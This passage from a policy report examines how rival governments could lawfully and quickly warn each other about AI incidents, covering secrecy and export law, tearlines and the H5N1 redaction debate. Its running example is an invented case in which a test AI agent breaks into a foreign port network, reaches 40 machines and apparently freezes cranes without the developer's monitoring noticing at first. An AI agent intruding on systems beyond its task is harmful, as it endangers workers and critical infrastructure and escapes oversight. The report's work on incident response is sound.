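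But a sender that caused the danger also has more reason to stay silent. It may fear retaliation, legal claims or embarrassment, and officials could describe any of these as a threat to national security. A waiver for AI incidents should therefore cover only information that would help the rival act against the sender. An anonymous warning is also riskier when the sender caused the danger. If B later traced both the tip and the intrusion to A, it might reasonably suspect that A had tried to hide an attack.

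The American trigger is also too narrow for most AI incidents because it requires a threat of deliberate physical harm. If an AI agent accidentally disabled a port's cranes and endangered the people working under them, the directive would not clearly apply. It would be even less likely to cover data theft.

In emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), Marcy Wheeler wrote that the NSA had secretly defined serious bodily harm to include threats to property, and argued that the agency might therefore have to warn a company such as Sony about a major hack. However, the directive has its own definition of serious bodily injury, which requires a substantial risk of death or serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. Techdirt added that the waivers would probably rule out most warnings about cyberattacks anyway. Governments that want to warn each other about AI incidents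 will need a separate threshold for damage to property and essential services.

The American duty to warn applies to attacks that have not happened yet, but a government may discover an AI intrusion into a network only after it has ended. A late warning can still help if a machine remains compromised or the flaw that let the agent in is still open. For example, OpenAI's late email about the Medicare intrusion led Australian officials to confirm the flaw. The sender also has to find someone who can act on the warning, such as the network's operator, the software's vendor or a national cybersecurity agency. A false alarm could do real damage, because disconnecting a port is expensive.

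### A decision test for the port case

In the invented port case, A's officials could adapt the American procedure into five questions:

1. **Can B still prevent some harm?** Yes. The developer has stopped the agent, but the 40 machines may still be compromised and anyone else who finds the flaw can use it.
2. **Does the port operator already know?** A has seen no sign that it does. If A is unsure, it should assume that the operator doesn't know.
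3. **What is the least B needs in order to act?** B needs the name of the affected software, the date of entry and confirmation that the agent has stopped. It doesn't need to know how the agent used the flaw.
4. **What would those facts reveal?** Mainly that A has such an agent and was slow to notice the intrusion. Leaving out the date of detection would not hide the delay if A sends the warning that same day. A could hide it only by waiting longer, which would leave the port exposed.
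5. **If this would help B too much, could A send less or use another route?** A should stay silent only if every useful version of the warning would cause more harm than it could prevent.

Someone who was not responsible for the failed monitoring should decide whether to warn B and record the reasons. If the arguments are closely balanced, A should warn. Here the case for warning is fairly clear, because B's technicians may find traces of the agent anyway, and A would then have to explain both the intrusion and why it had said nothing.

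## Checking what secrecy and export law allow

Once A's officials in the invented port case decide to warn B, they need to find out which facts they can legally send. Suppose A has American law and treats B as that law treats China. Secrecy law then covers whatever A's government has classified, and export law covers some technical information even if a private company owns it. Separate rules protect what companies tell regulators in confidence. Sending a fact can be legal under one set of rules but illegal under another, so officials in a hurry may assume that a whole warning is illegal when only part of it is.

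### Who may release a secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the American rules for classified information. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An AI developer's logs are therefore not classified merely because they are sensitive, although an agency may be able to classify the copy it receives. The order also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, so A could not use it to hide slow monitoring unless revealing the delay would also damage national security.

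The official who classified a fact can declassify it, as can some superiors. An agency can also share another agency's classified information with a foreign government without declassifying it, if the other agency consents, the President directs it, or a statute, the executive order on classification or one of the order's directives permits it.

ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Intelligence Community Directive 403) gives more detailed rules for intelligence. Designated officers at each agency can approve a disclosure only if they expect an identifiable benefit to the United States and believe the recipient will probably protect the information and not use it against American interests. A rival would usually fail the second condition. In exceptional cases, however, officers may share intelligence with a government whose safeguards are likely to be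 inadequate, if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a leak.

A companion document, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, counts support for a bilateral agreement or arrangement as a benefit. American officials could therefore argue that a warning sent through the new channel with China passes the benefit test. Under the same criteria, agencies generally need approval from the Director of National Intelligence to release certain facts, including the identity of a source and intelligence about the recipient country. If A's spies had learned from the port operator's emails that it had not noticed the intrusion, A would need the Director's approval to reveal that. Agencies also may not pass on an allied government's intelligence without its consent.

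Agencies should normally answer a request to share intelligence within seven working days, which is at least nine calendar days. In the port case, that could double the time before the operator learns anything. The directive allows faster answers in exceptional cases. An agency that refuses to share must give its reasons in writing and consider alternative wording.

Different rules apply if the incident involves a military system. The National Disclosure Policy governs classified military information, and a committee led by the Defense Department decides on exceptions. Secret nuclear weapons data can go only to a government that has a formal cooperation agreement covering it. Before an incident, officials would need to know which rules apply, because the same report could go to both the AI channel and the planned military channel.

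### What counts as an emergency

The executive order allows the head of an agency, or someone the head has designated, to disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible to see it, in response to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. The order does not limit this to threats against Americans. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly tell the agency that produced the information. The information stays classified afterwards.

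Intelligence agencies have a narrower version of this shortcut. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows it only if routine procedures would be too slow, and does not count planning for events more than 24 hours away as an emergency. Its examples concern American, allied, coalition or friendly lives and property, or joint operations vital to American interests, and none mentions a rival's citizens. The list is only illustrative, so a lawyer could argue that dock workers in a rival's port qualify, but a duty officer might be reluctant to rely on that argument.

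The shortcut probably wouldn't apply to the invented port case, because the developer has stopped the agent and nobody expects a death within a day. The argument for using it would be much stronger if the agent still controlled cranes with people working beneath them. The guidance also calls for the foreign recipient to promise to protect the information. Since A could hardly enforce that promise against a rival, it should disclose only what it would be willing to let B's military read.

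### When a warning counts as an export

Export law applies to conversations as well as goods. *Export*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers any transmission out of the United States. It also covers giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under BIS's *Release*, a spoken or written exchange is enough to transfer technology or source code. A phone call between an American official and a Chinese one could therefore be an export.

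Whether export law covers what rivals share depends on the information. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information generally falls outside the regulations if it does not meet their definition of "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Instructions for building a tool to break into networks meet that definition, but the date an intruder entered a network does not.

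eCFR's *Published*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, also exempts published information, meaning unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. Other governments have interpreted such exemptions more narrowly. The Netherlands, for example, required an export licence for a 2012 flu paper before a journal could publish it.

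Under the exemption, A could post a dangerous method on a public website without a licence, but might need one to send the same text privately to B. Publishing it would reveal the method to every potential attacker, so officials should not use publication as a way around the licence. The exemption is more useful for facts that are already public, which A can send without asking BIS.

### The exemption for people fixing a flaw

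The export rules that matter most in a hacking incident come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. In 2013, the group agreed to control products that command or deliver "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. The term roughly means software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run an attacker's instructions.

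BIS proposed an American version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many warned that the controls were too broad and could cripple legitimate security research, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The United States went back to the group to renegotiate. In December 2017, the group published changes that exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

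Both exemptions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) define vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. A national computer emergency team would normally qualify, but an intelligence service with no part in the repair would not. The sender is also limited to what is "necessary", and a full record of an AI agent's actions probably contains much that nobody needs for the repair.

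American rules are stricter for software and equipment. BIS's License Exception ACE lets exporters send controlled cybersecurity items to most destinations without applying for a licence. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* withholds this permission for government users in countries in Country Group D, even for incident response. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that China is in that group's subgroup of countries under an American arms embargo. A few exceptions allow exports to emergency teams, police and courts in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are also in a more favoured group.

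The definition of a government user includes any port in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board, so B's port operator might qualify even if it is run as an ordinary business. The definition also covers anyone acting for a government. One company objected that exporters would have to check security researchers for government ties before talking to them. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that without this rule the governments in Group D could obtain the items through intermediaries.

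The FAQs warn that exports to Group D governments need a licence even for incident response, but this applies only to cybersecurity items. Technology that qualifies for the Wassenaar exemption is no longer a cybersecurity item, and BIS confirms that this is so even when the recipient is a government. A can therefore explain a flaw to B's emergency team without a licence, though an official who read only the warning might conclude that A cannot tell B anything technical. A would still need a licence to send the team software built to command an attack, and Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes the relief as limited.

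Most of a first warning doesn't need the exemption. BIS says these controls don't cover descriptions of attackers' tactics, the names of products that may have a flaw, or alerts telling network owners that someone may have broken in. Attack code that exploits a flaw is also generally not a cybersecurity item, although military attack code may fall under stricter arms rules. A could therefore need a licence to send B a testing tool but not the code used to break into the port, so export law is a poor guide to what is safe to send.

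### When the government is the exporter

An American agency may be able to avoid the licence requirement by sending the information itself. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes License Exception GOV, which covers exports that an agency makes to carry out a lawful government programme with a foreign government. The agreement on an incident channel might count as such a programme, but neither government has published terms that would settle this. The exception does not apply when an agency merely forwards something for a private party, so an agency that wrote its own warning from a developer's report would have a stronger claim to it than one that attached the developer's files.

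Arms export rules are less flexible. The eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government* allows agencies to make some transfers of defence articles without a licence, but not transfers inconsistent with an American arms embargo. If A's agent were part of a weapons system, A could not use this exemption to give B the agent's technical data. A could still give B facts that do not meet the definition of defence technical data, such as the date the agent entered the port's network.

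### Model weights after the diffusion rule

The United States formally had a specific export control on model weights for a time. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that these weights were put in a new category, 4E091, and that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

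BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The special control on weights should have ended with the rest of the rule, but an exporter would still need to check the amended control list and the general restrictions on particular users and uses. Controls on weights can do little about copies that are already public because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

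This history matters less for incident warnings than it might seem, because the recipient almost never needs the weights. Even if criminals stole a model, the sender could describe the theft and the danger without sharing a copy.

### Chinese law on the reply

B's officials face their own legal checks when they reply, and Chinese officials would face the same checks if a Chinese system caused an incident abroad. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and economic and social development, among other subjects. Agencies need approval under separate state rules before giving such secrets to foreigners. The revised law also requires them to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked.

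The penalties are a strong reason for caution. Under Chinese criminal law, unlawfully giving state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death if the harm is particularly grave. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, intelligence includes unpublished matters that affect national security or interests, so an engineer at a port could not easily tell whether the port's logs qualify.

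China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese port operator would need approval to send its logs to the FBI. The ban might not cover sharing with an American cybersecurity agency that has no police role, but sending "important data" abroad generally requires a security assessment by China's internet regulator. Under rules issued in 2024, companies need to seek this assessment for important data only if the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data is in this category.

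China's Export Control Law covers technical data related to military and dual-use goods, and a separate catalogue lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In 2020, the government added some AI technologies to the catalogue, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. Reporting that a Chinese recommendation system had failed would not transfer the technology, but explaining its algorithm might.

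Under these laws, China's leaders can approve almost any disclosure, but a duty officer can approve very little. If Beijing wants to answer through the channel within hours, it will need to decide in advance who may release which facts. The same laws do not stop Chinese companies from informing their own government, and China requires software makers to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. A sender should therefore assume that a private message to a company in China may reach the government.

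### What companies report in confidence

A government may know about an incident only because a company reported it. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They would need such an agreement with China before sending a company's report there.

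Article 78 also preserves any rights and duties the authorities have to issue warnings, including when they cooperate across borders. This suggests that they could tell a foreign government that a product is dangerous without handing over the confidential report, though it does not seem to give them a new power to release trade secrets.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients of AI incident reports, so a report would have to reach them through the federal government. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider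 the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

Federal officials would then have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The simplest solution is to ask the company for permission. The company can also warn the victim directly, as OpenAI did when it emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. Officials would still want to see a company's message to a rival before it went out, because the company might not realise that a fact in it reveals something about the government's defences.

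### The port case, fact by fact

In the table's invented scenario, the developer's own monitoring found the intrusion, B's government owns 30 percent of the port operator, and the recipient is B's computer emergency team.

| Fact | Secrecy law | Export law | Company confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the flawed software | Not classified | No licence needed | Unlikely to be a trade secret |
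| Date of entry, and that the agent has stopped | Not classified | No licence needed | Unlikely to be a trade secret |
| List of the 40 machines | Not classified if it comes from the agent's logs; the Director must approve if it comes from spying on the port | No licence needed | Mostly concerns the operator's own network |
| Traces left by the agent | Not classified | Usually no licence, unless they include controlled software | May reveal how the agent works, so A should ask the developer |
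| How the agent used the flaw | Not classified, unless an agency has classified its copy | Exempt if the emergency team needs it for the repair | Probably confidential |
| Software built to command attacks | Classified if an intelligence agency built it for secret work | Licence needed, unless A can use the exception for government exports | Probably a trade secret |
| How the developer's monitoring works | Not classified, unless it relies on secret government methods | Depends on the technical detail | Probably a trade secret |

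The first two rows contain the facts B needs to act. They pass every check, so A could send them the same day. The answers would change if an intelligence agency had found the intrusion, because even the date could then be classified. If the information came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, A would also need permission from a court or under the relevant statute.

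### What officials fear, and how to make a lawful warning faster

A's officials may not send B an ally's intelligence without consent, a company's trade secrets without authority, or controlled attack software without a licence or an exception. But no general American rule forbids technical contact with a rival during an incident. Officials may still avoid it because wilfully breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while staying silent is rarely punished. Even a careful official can misjudge when a licence is needed. For example, BIS says a training event for a company's security staff in a restricted country needs one if government officials from that country are also expected. A technical call with the port's engineers could raise the same problem if A planned to share controlled software.

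Pre-cleared templates would probably help most for the least effort. Lawyers from the intelligence agencies, BIS and the foreign ministry could agree on a form with fields for the affected product, the dates, the current danger and a contact. A duty officer could then fill in the form without a new review if the facts came from an unclassified source. When companies report an incident, they could consent in advance to sharing the same fields. A template would be less useful for an unusual incident, and officials would need to keep unreviewed technical detail out of any free-text box.

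Classified facts need a standing authorisation. The President could direct agencies to release certain kinds of fact through the channel, or the Director of National Intelligence could issue guidance under Directive 403. The authorisation would remove the seven-day wait in the cases it covered, but it would also commit the government before anyone knew the details of an incident. It should therefore cover only a few kinds of fact and let a senior official stop a release. It could not override a statute, such as the one that protects nuclear weapons data.

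An emergency licence exception is harder to justify, because it would mainly allow exports of attack software and related equipment, which the recipient seldom needs and BIS has good reason to keep from a rival. The exception could give China's emergency team the permission that teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan already have, perhaps only during a declared incident. A short public statement from BIS that an ordinary incident warning needs no licence would reduce the fear more, and at less risk.

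## Writing a version that protects sources

In the invented port case, A can send what the developer's logs show without exposing a spy. But A's intelligence service may know more than the developer, because it may already have been watching the port. If some of that knowledge would help B, A has to write it up so that B can use it without working out how A got it. This version is called a tearline, like the one in the American duty-to-warn procedure, because a reader could tear it off the secret report and pass it on. Congress called for tearlines in a 2004 law (Aftergood, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, 2012).

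### The American rules for tearlines

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209, September 2012) sets the rules for tearlines, which are versions of a report that leave out sensitive sources and methods and other operational information. The facts and judgements in a tearline must be consistent with the original report, so a drafter can leave things out but can't change a date to mislead the reader or turn "possibly" into "certainly".

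Agencies may leave out eight categories of information:

- details that identify a source, and related operational information
- counterintelligence
- covert action
- information from sensitive contacts in foreign services
- information from a foreign government that has restricted its use
- "sensitive compartmented information", the most tightly held intelligence
- anything that a court order forbids them to share
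- anything else that the head of an agency exempts with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence

Many reports about threats must come with a tearline from the start. For other reports, an official can request one and propose the wording, which needs approval from the agency that wrote the report. The agency generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the official can appeal.

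The directive also requires a credibility label on tearlines about unevaluated threats inside the United States. "Undetermined" means the agency knows too little to assess the source, and "potentially credible" means it has some basis for believing the source. Both labels describe the source, not the likelihood of an attack. If an agency changes its mind about a source, it must tell everyone who received the tearline. A rival would also need a correction if A found a mistake in the developer's logs, although the directive doesn't entitle foreign governments to one.

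### How a released detail exposes a source

On 30 August 2019, President Trump tweeted a photograph of an Iranian launch pad where a rocket had exploded. The photograph was sharp enough to show writing on the edge of the pad. Amateur satellite trackers soon traced it to USA 224, a classified American satellite, though some experts had thought a drone took it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019). Marco Langbroek, a tracker in the Netherlands, calculated the camera's position from the apparent shape of the circular pad. He and another researcher then used the shadows of nearby towers to work out the time. Both results matched USA 224, which had flown near the site at 2:14 p.m.

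The trackers already knew the satellite's orbit, so the photograph mainly revealed how much detail its camera could capture. Robert Cardillo, a former head of the agency that produced the image, said in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (Brumfiel, 2022) that other countries had certainly studied it to learn about American satellites. He had no direct evidence of this, but said the United States would have set up a task force if Russia had published such a picture.

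The disclosure was also unnecessary. Commercial satellite images had already shown smoke rising from the pad, and the news had broken the day before the tweet, according to MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019). Cardillo said that when officials wanted to publish a secret image, he often suggested a lower-resolution commercial one instead.

Quoting an intercepted message word for word is just as risky. In May 1927, the British Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, read out Soviet diplomatic telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. Hansard (1927), the official record of debates, shows that Baldwin gave their dates and said at one point that a word was missing. Soviet officials could compare the text with their own copies, and the missing word suggested an imperfect interception or decryption more than a stolen document.

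A government may not notice the damage from a disclosure for years. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) reports that Germany began an urgent effort to strengthen its codes within weeks of hundreds of British decrypts reaching it in March 1927. The effort included an improved version of its Enigma cipher machine. German radio traffic did not change at the time, and captured documents later revealed the effort.

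### Techniques for hiding the source

Drafters can make a time or place less precise. "On Thursday afternoon" fits many more sources than "at 2:14 p.m." This works only if the attachments are equally vague. The shadows in Trump's photograph would have revealed the time regardless of the caption, and the timestamps in an AI developer's log file could do the same.

They can also drop any detail that only one sensor could have captured. The writing on the launch pad was such a detail, and it didn't help the public understand the accident. An exact quotation from a private email is another. During the Second World War, Britain normally sent its commanders summaries or paraphrases of decrypted German messages, according to Finest Hour (2011), a journal about Winston Churchill. Churchill once sent General Wavell the full translated text of a message because he thought Wavell needed to know the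 Germans' precise plans. Paraphrasing can therefore remove details that even a reader on the same side needs.

Another technique is to credit a fact to a source that could plausibly have supplied it. Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, described an elaborate version in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993). When decrypts revealed the route of an enemy supply ship in the Mediterranean, a British aircraft or submarine had to "sight" the ship and report it by radio before British forces attacked. The Germans and Italians heard these reports and assumed that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25.

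Britain also disguised its decrypts by inventing false sources for them. Churchill called them "Boniface" so that an enemy who came across the name would think of a master spy, according to a history on the U.S. Department of Defense website. When Britain sent the Soviet Union intelligence from decrypts, it credited senior German officers supposedly passing news through Switzerland. But by 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park was giving Moscow actual decrypts, so Hinsley concluded that Soviet officials must by then have known where the intelligence came from. The British did not discover the agent until after the war.

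A sender should credit an AI incident report only to a source that actually supports the reported fact, as a commercial photograph supports the claim that a rocket exploded. An invented source might hide the real one for a while, but a rival that discovered the lie would have good reason to doubt the rest of the warning.

A drafter can also share a judgement without its evidence. A reader who is told "We believe the attack will come from the north" knows what to prepare for without seeing the intercepted order behind that belief. But the reader has to take the judgement on trust, which is difficult for a rival.

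Careful wording can't hide a pattern in what the sender does. In the Atlantic, Britain used decrypts to steer convoys away from German submarines. The Germans saw that they were finding fewer convoys even with more submarines at sea, and they held an inquiry into whether Enigma was safe. In the port case, B might notice the pattern if A sent a warning each time the port's staff emailed one another about a fault.

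### Churchill's warning to Stalin

Britain's warning to the Soviet Union in April 1941 was so short that it may have been useless. Decrypted messages had shown that Germany began moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then reversed the order after a coup in Yugoslavia. Churchill concluded that Hitler intended to invade the Soviet Union. On 3 April he wrote to Stalin describing the movements and attributed the information to "a trusted agent". He added that Stalin would readily appreciate the significance of the movements, but did not say what he thought they meant. The Churchill Archives Centre (1941) catalogue confirms that the information came from Enigma.

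Churchill's memoir *The Grand Alliance*, in the Distributed Proofreaders Canada edition, prints the correspondence that followed. Stafford Cripps, the ambassador in Moscow, had just sent the Soviet government a long warning of his own. He objected that the Soviets would not understand why Britain was so formally delivering "so short and fragmentary a commentary" on facts they already knew. The Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, had supplied the missing explanation, that Hitler meant to attack sooner or later. Cripps left it out, partly because he couldn't tell whether it belonged in the message. He passed on Churchill's text on 19 April, 16 days after Churchill wrote it and about two months before Germany invaded on 22 June.

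Secrecy was one reason for the short message, but Churchill wrote that he had also kept it "short and cryptic" to catch Stalin's attention. A fuller warning might have failed too, because in mid-June the Soviet government was still publicly dismissing reports of a coming war as propaganda. Britain's own Joint Intelligence Committee did not report until 12 June that Hitler had decided to attack.

Even so, Churchill was wrong to cut the prediction of a German invasion. Anyone in Europe could have made that prediction, so leaving it out did nothing to protect Enigma and made the message harder to understand. The precise troop movements, which he kept, might have pointed to the decrypts. A drafter who has to shorten a warning should usually cut the evidence first and keep the conclusion and the advice.

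### Writing for release from the start

Cutting a finished secret report for release is slow, because someone has to trace each sentence to its source and decide whether to keep it. It is quicker to write for outside readers from the first draft. ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), an earlier version of Directive 208, called this "write-to-release" and described it as sanitizing a report in advance. It encouraged agencies to write the main report at a lower level of secrecy and add a note that a more secret version existed.

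The current version, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), ranks knowing who the readers are and what they need first among its five principles. When two sources report similar information with similar credibility, the author should use the less secret one. Cardillo's preference for commercial images follows the same logic. The directive extends the consistency rule to confidence levels, so a sanitized version can't make a judgement sound more or less certain than the original.

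An incident team could apply this by keeping two files. The first would contain only what the developer's logs, the vendor and public sources support. The second would hold everything from spies and intercepts and note which facts in the first file it confirms. The duty officer could then draft the warning from the first file and consult the second only to check that the warning is not misleading. ODNI expects this approach to speed up release decisions but gives no figures for the time saved. Some reports will need every source and so will still need a separate tearline.

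### The port case: a secret paragraph and its tearline

Suppose that A's intelligence service has been reading the port operator's emails. This secret paragraph, like the software it names, is invented:

> Developer logs show that an unreleased agent entered the port operator's network on 3 March through an unknown flaw in QuayDesk, a cargo-booking program. It reached 40 machines, including the crane-scheduling server, before the developer stopped it on 12 March. In emails we intercepted, the operator's night engineer reported at 02:37 on 9 March that two cranes had frozen and blamed a faulty update. We judge with high confidence that the agent caused the fault and that the operator has not discovered the intrusion.

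A could send B this tearline, also invented:

> An AI agent from a test in Country A entered the port operator's network on 3 March through a flaw in the cargo-booking program QuayDesk. The developer has stopped the agent. Its logs show that the agent reached 40 machines, including the crane-scheduling server. Any crane fault since 3 March may be related to the intrusion. No fix for the flaw exists yet. The operator should disconnect QuayDesk and check the cranes before anyone works beneath them.

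The tearline omits the engineer's email and the two frozen cranes. Only someone reading the operator's messages could know that an engineer had blamed an update at 02:37, so B's security service could quickly work out whose email A had read. The omissions also deprive B of its best clue to what the agent did.

The warning about the cranes can stay because the developer's logs independently show that the agent reached the scheduling server, so the sentence doesn't point to a second source. The attribution is also true, and A could produce the log entries if B asked for them. "Since 3 March" replaces an exact minute on 9 March, so the port's engineers have to review every crane fault in the period instead of one.

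The judgement is harder to handle, because only the emails make A highly confident that the agent froze the two cranes. Someone applying Directive 208 strictly could object that "may be connected" understates what A believes. A could reply that the sentence covers every crane fault since 3 March, including some that A knows nothing about. B still loses something important, because an operator that hears only of a possible connection may keep the cranes running. The advice to check them first partly makes up for that. If A thought the operator would ignore the advice and someone might die, A should consider giving up the source.

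A also leaves out its belief that the operator has not noticed the intrusion. B has no use for this information, and including it would suggest that A was reading the operator's emails. A drops "unreleased" and "12 March" to limit what it reveals about capabilities, not to protect a source.

### Where the method falls short for AI incidents

Tearlines work best among people who follow the same rules. ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on secrecy markings, makes American intelligence staff responsible for applying the markings correctly. B's officials have no such duty and could forward a tearline to their own hackers. They also couldn't use its reference number to find the full report, as an American reader with the right clearance can. The two governments could at least agree in advance on what their confidence terms mean and name a contact for questions.

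The recipient may also be careless. Hinsley recalled that Britain limited what it told the Soviet Union partly because decrypts showed that Germany was reading Soviet codes. A should assume that anyone who can read B's messages will read the warning too.

A more basic problem is that the incident itself may be the secret. The tearline hides the intercepted emails well, but it reveals that A has an AI agent able to break into a foreign port. Rewording can't remove that fact, because it is the substance of the warning. None of the first seven categories in Directive 209 clearly covers it, so an agency would have to use the eighth, a special exemption, and would then have little left to send.

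The deadlines could also be too long. ODNI counts a request as urgent only if the threat is to Americans or the United States, so a request on behalf of a rival's port would normally be routine. If the agency wrote the tearline first and then decided whether to release it to a foreign government, it could take seven days for the first step and at least nine for the second. Even 24 hours is long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which peaked over three days. Both directives were still on ODNI's list in April 2026, with a note that its policies were under review. A revision could extend the urgent deadline to threats to foreign lives and essential services, but a duty officer would save more time by preparing a releasable draft before anyone asked for one.

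## Withholding dangerous methods: the H5N1 papers

A tearline hides how the sender learned something, but it doesn't make hazard information safe to share. In the invented port case, the clearest example of such information is how the agent used the flaw in QuayDesk. A could tell B what happened and leave out the method. American officials tried this with two bird flu papers in December 2011 and gave up four months later.

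### The plan to publish the finding without the method

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it have died. By 2011, two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on its work to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

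The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, how the teams should communicate their results. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's nonbinding advice to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had reviewed only six papers since its creation in 2004 and had never asked for such cuts before, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

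According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle, on the condition that the US government find a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. No private channel for doing this existed yet.

### The arguments over redaction

Board members defended their advice in *Science* in January 2012. They feared that a person, an organisation or a government could use the details to build a virus that would kill more people than the 1918 flu. They also thought the public could get most of the benefit from the basic result. Before the experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The experiments showed that it could, and governments could start preparing without knowing how the teams had done it. The board also worried that full publication would lead more laboratories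 to work on the viruses and make an accidental release more likely.

Opponents replied that the people watching for a pandemic needed the details. A laboratory testing samples from infected poultry could look for the specific genetic changes the two teams had found, but could do little with a general statement that H5N1 might adapt. This was the hardest problem for the board's plan, because the same details would also help an attacker.

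Critics also doubted that redaction would keep the method secret. The teams had used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, said that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. These points weaken the case for redaction, but missing details could still slow down someone with less skill or fewer contacts.

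Withholding the methods also raised a question of fairness. The teams had received their virus samples through a World Health Organization (WHO) network that relies on countries to share what they find. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's members had agreed that countries supplying viruses should share in the benefits of the research. A country that had supplied samples might reasonably object if American officials decided whether its scientists could read the results.

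### Why the private channel never opened

WHO brought 22 people, mostly flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and discussed who could receive the details missing from the redacted versions. To share these details selectively, they would have needed to agree on criteria for access and on an organisation to apply them. No existing body had the authority to choose recipients for every country, and the laboratories with a claim to the information were spread around the world.

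US export law made this harder, because details cut from a paper could lose the exemption for published information. A foreign laboratory could then have needed a licence to receive details it would otherwise have read in a journal. A US policy issued that March warned in a footnote that restricting publication might have such consequences.

Freedom-of-information law created a different difficulty, because anyone could request the full papers if a US agency held them. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for classified information and trade secrets, but none written for dangerous unclassified research. Classifying the details would have protected them from such requests, but would also have shut out most of the foreign health officials the channel was meant to serve. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative* (2012) described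 a binary choice between open communication and heavy restriction such as classification.

No one could stop recipients from passing the details on, either. A public health laboratory, for example, has to brief its own staff and government. The participants in Geneva concluded that they could not set up a workable system quickly enough and that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. They preferred full publication after a delay, to allow time for a safety review and for explaining the work to the public. Flu researchers had a professional interest in full publication. American officials still disagreed with the group's conclusion when the meeting ended.

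The government could have started earlier. About five years before, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that officials would need a system for sharing such research with vetted readers. Steinbruner said they had told the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's chair, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

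### The board's reversal and the Dutch licence

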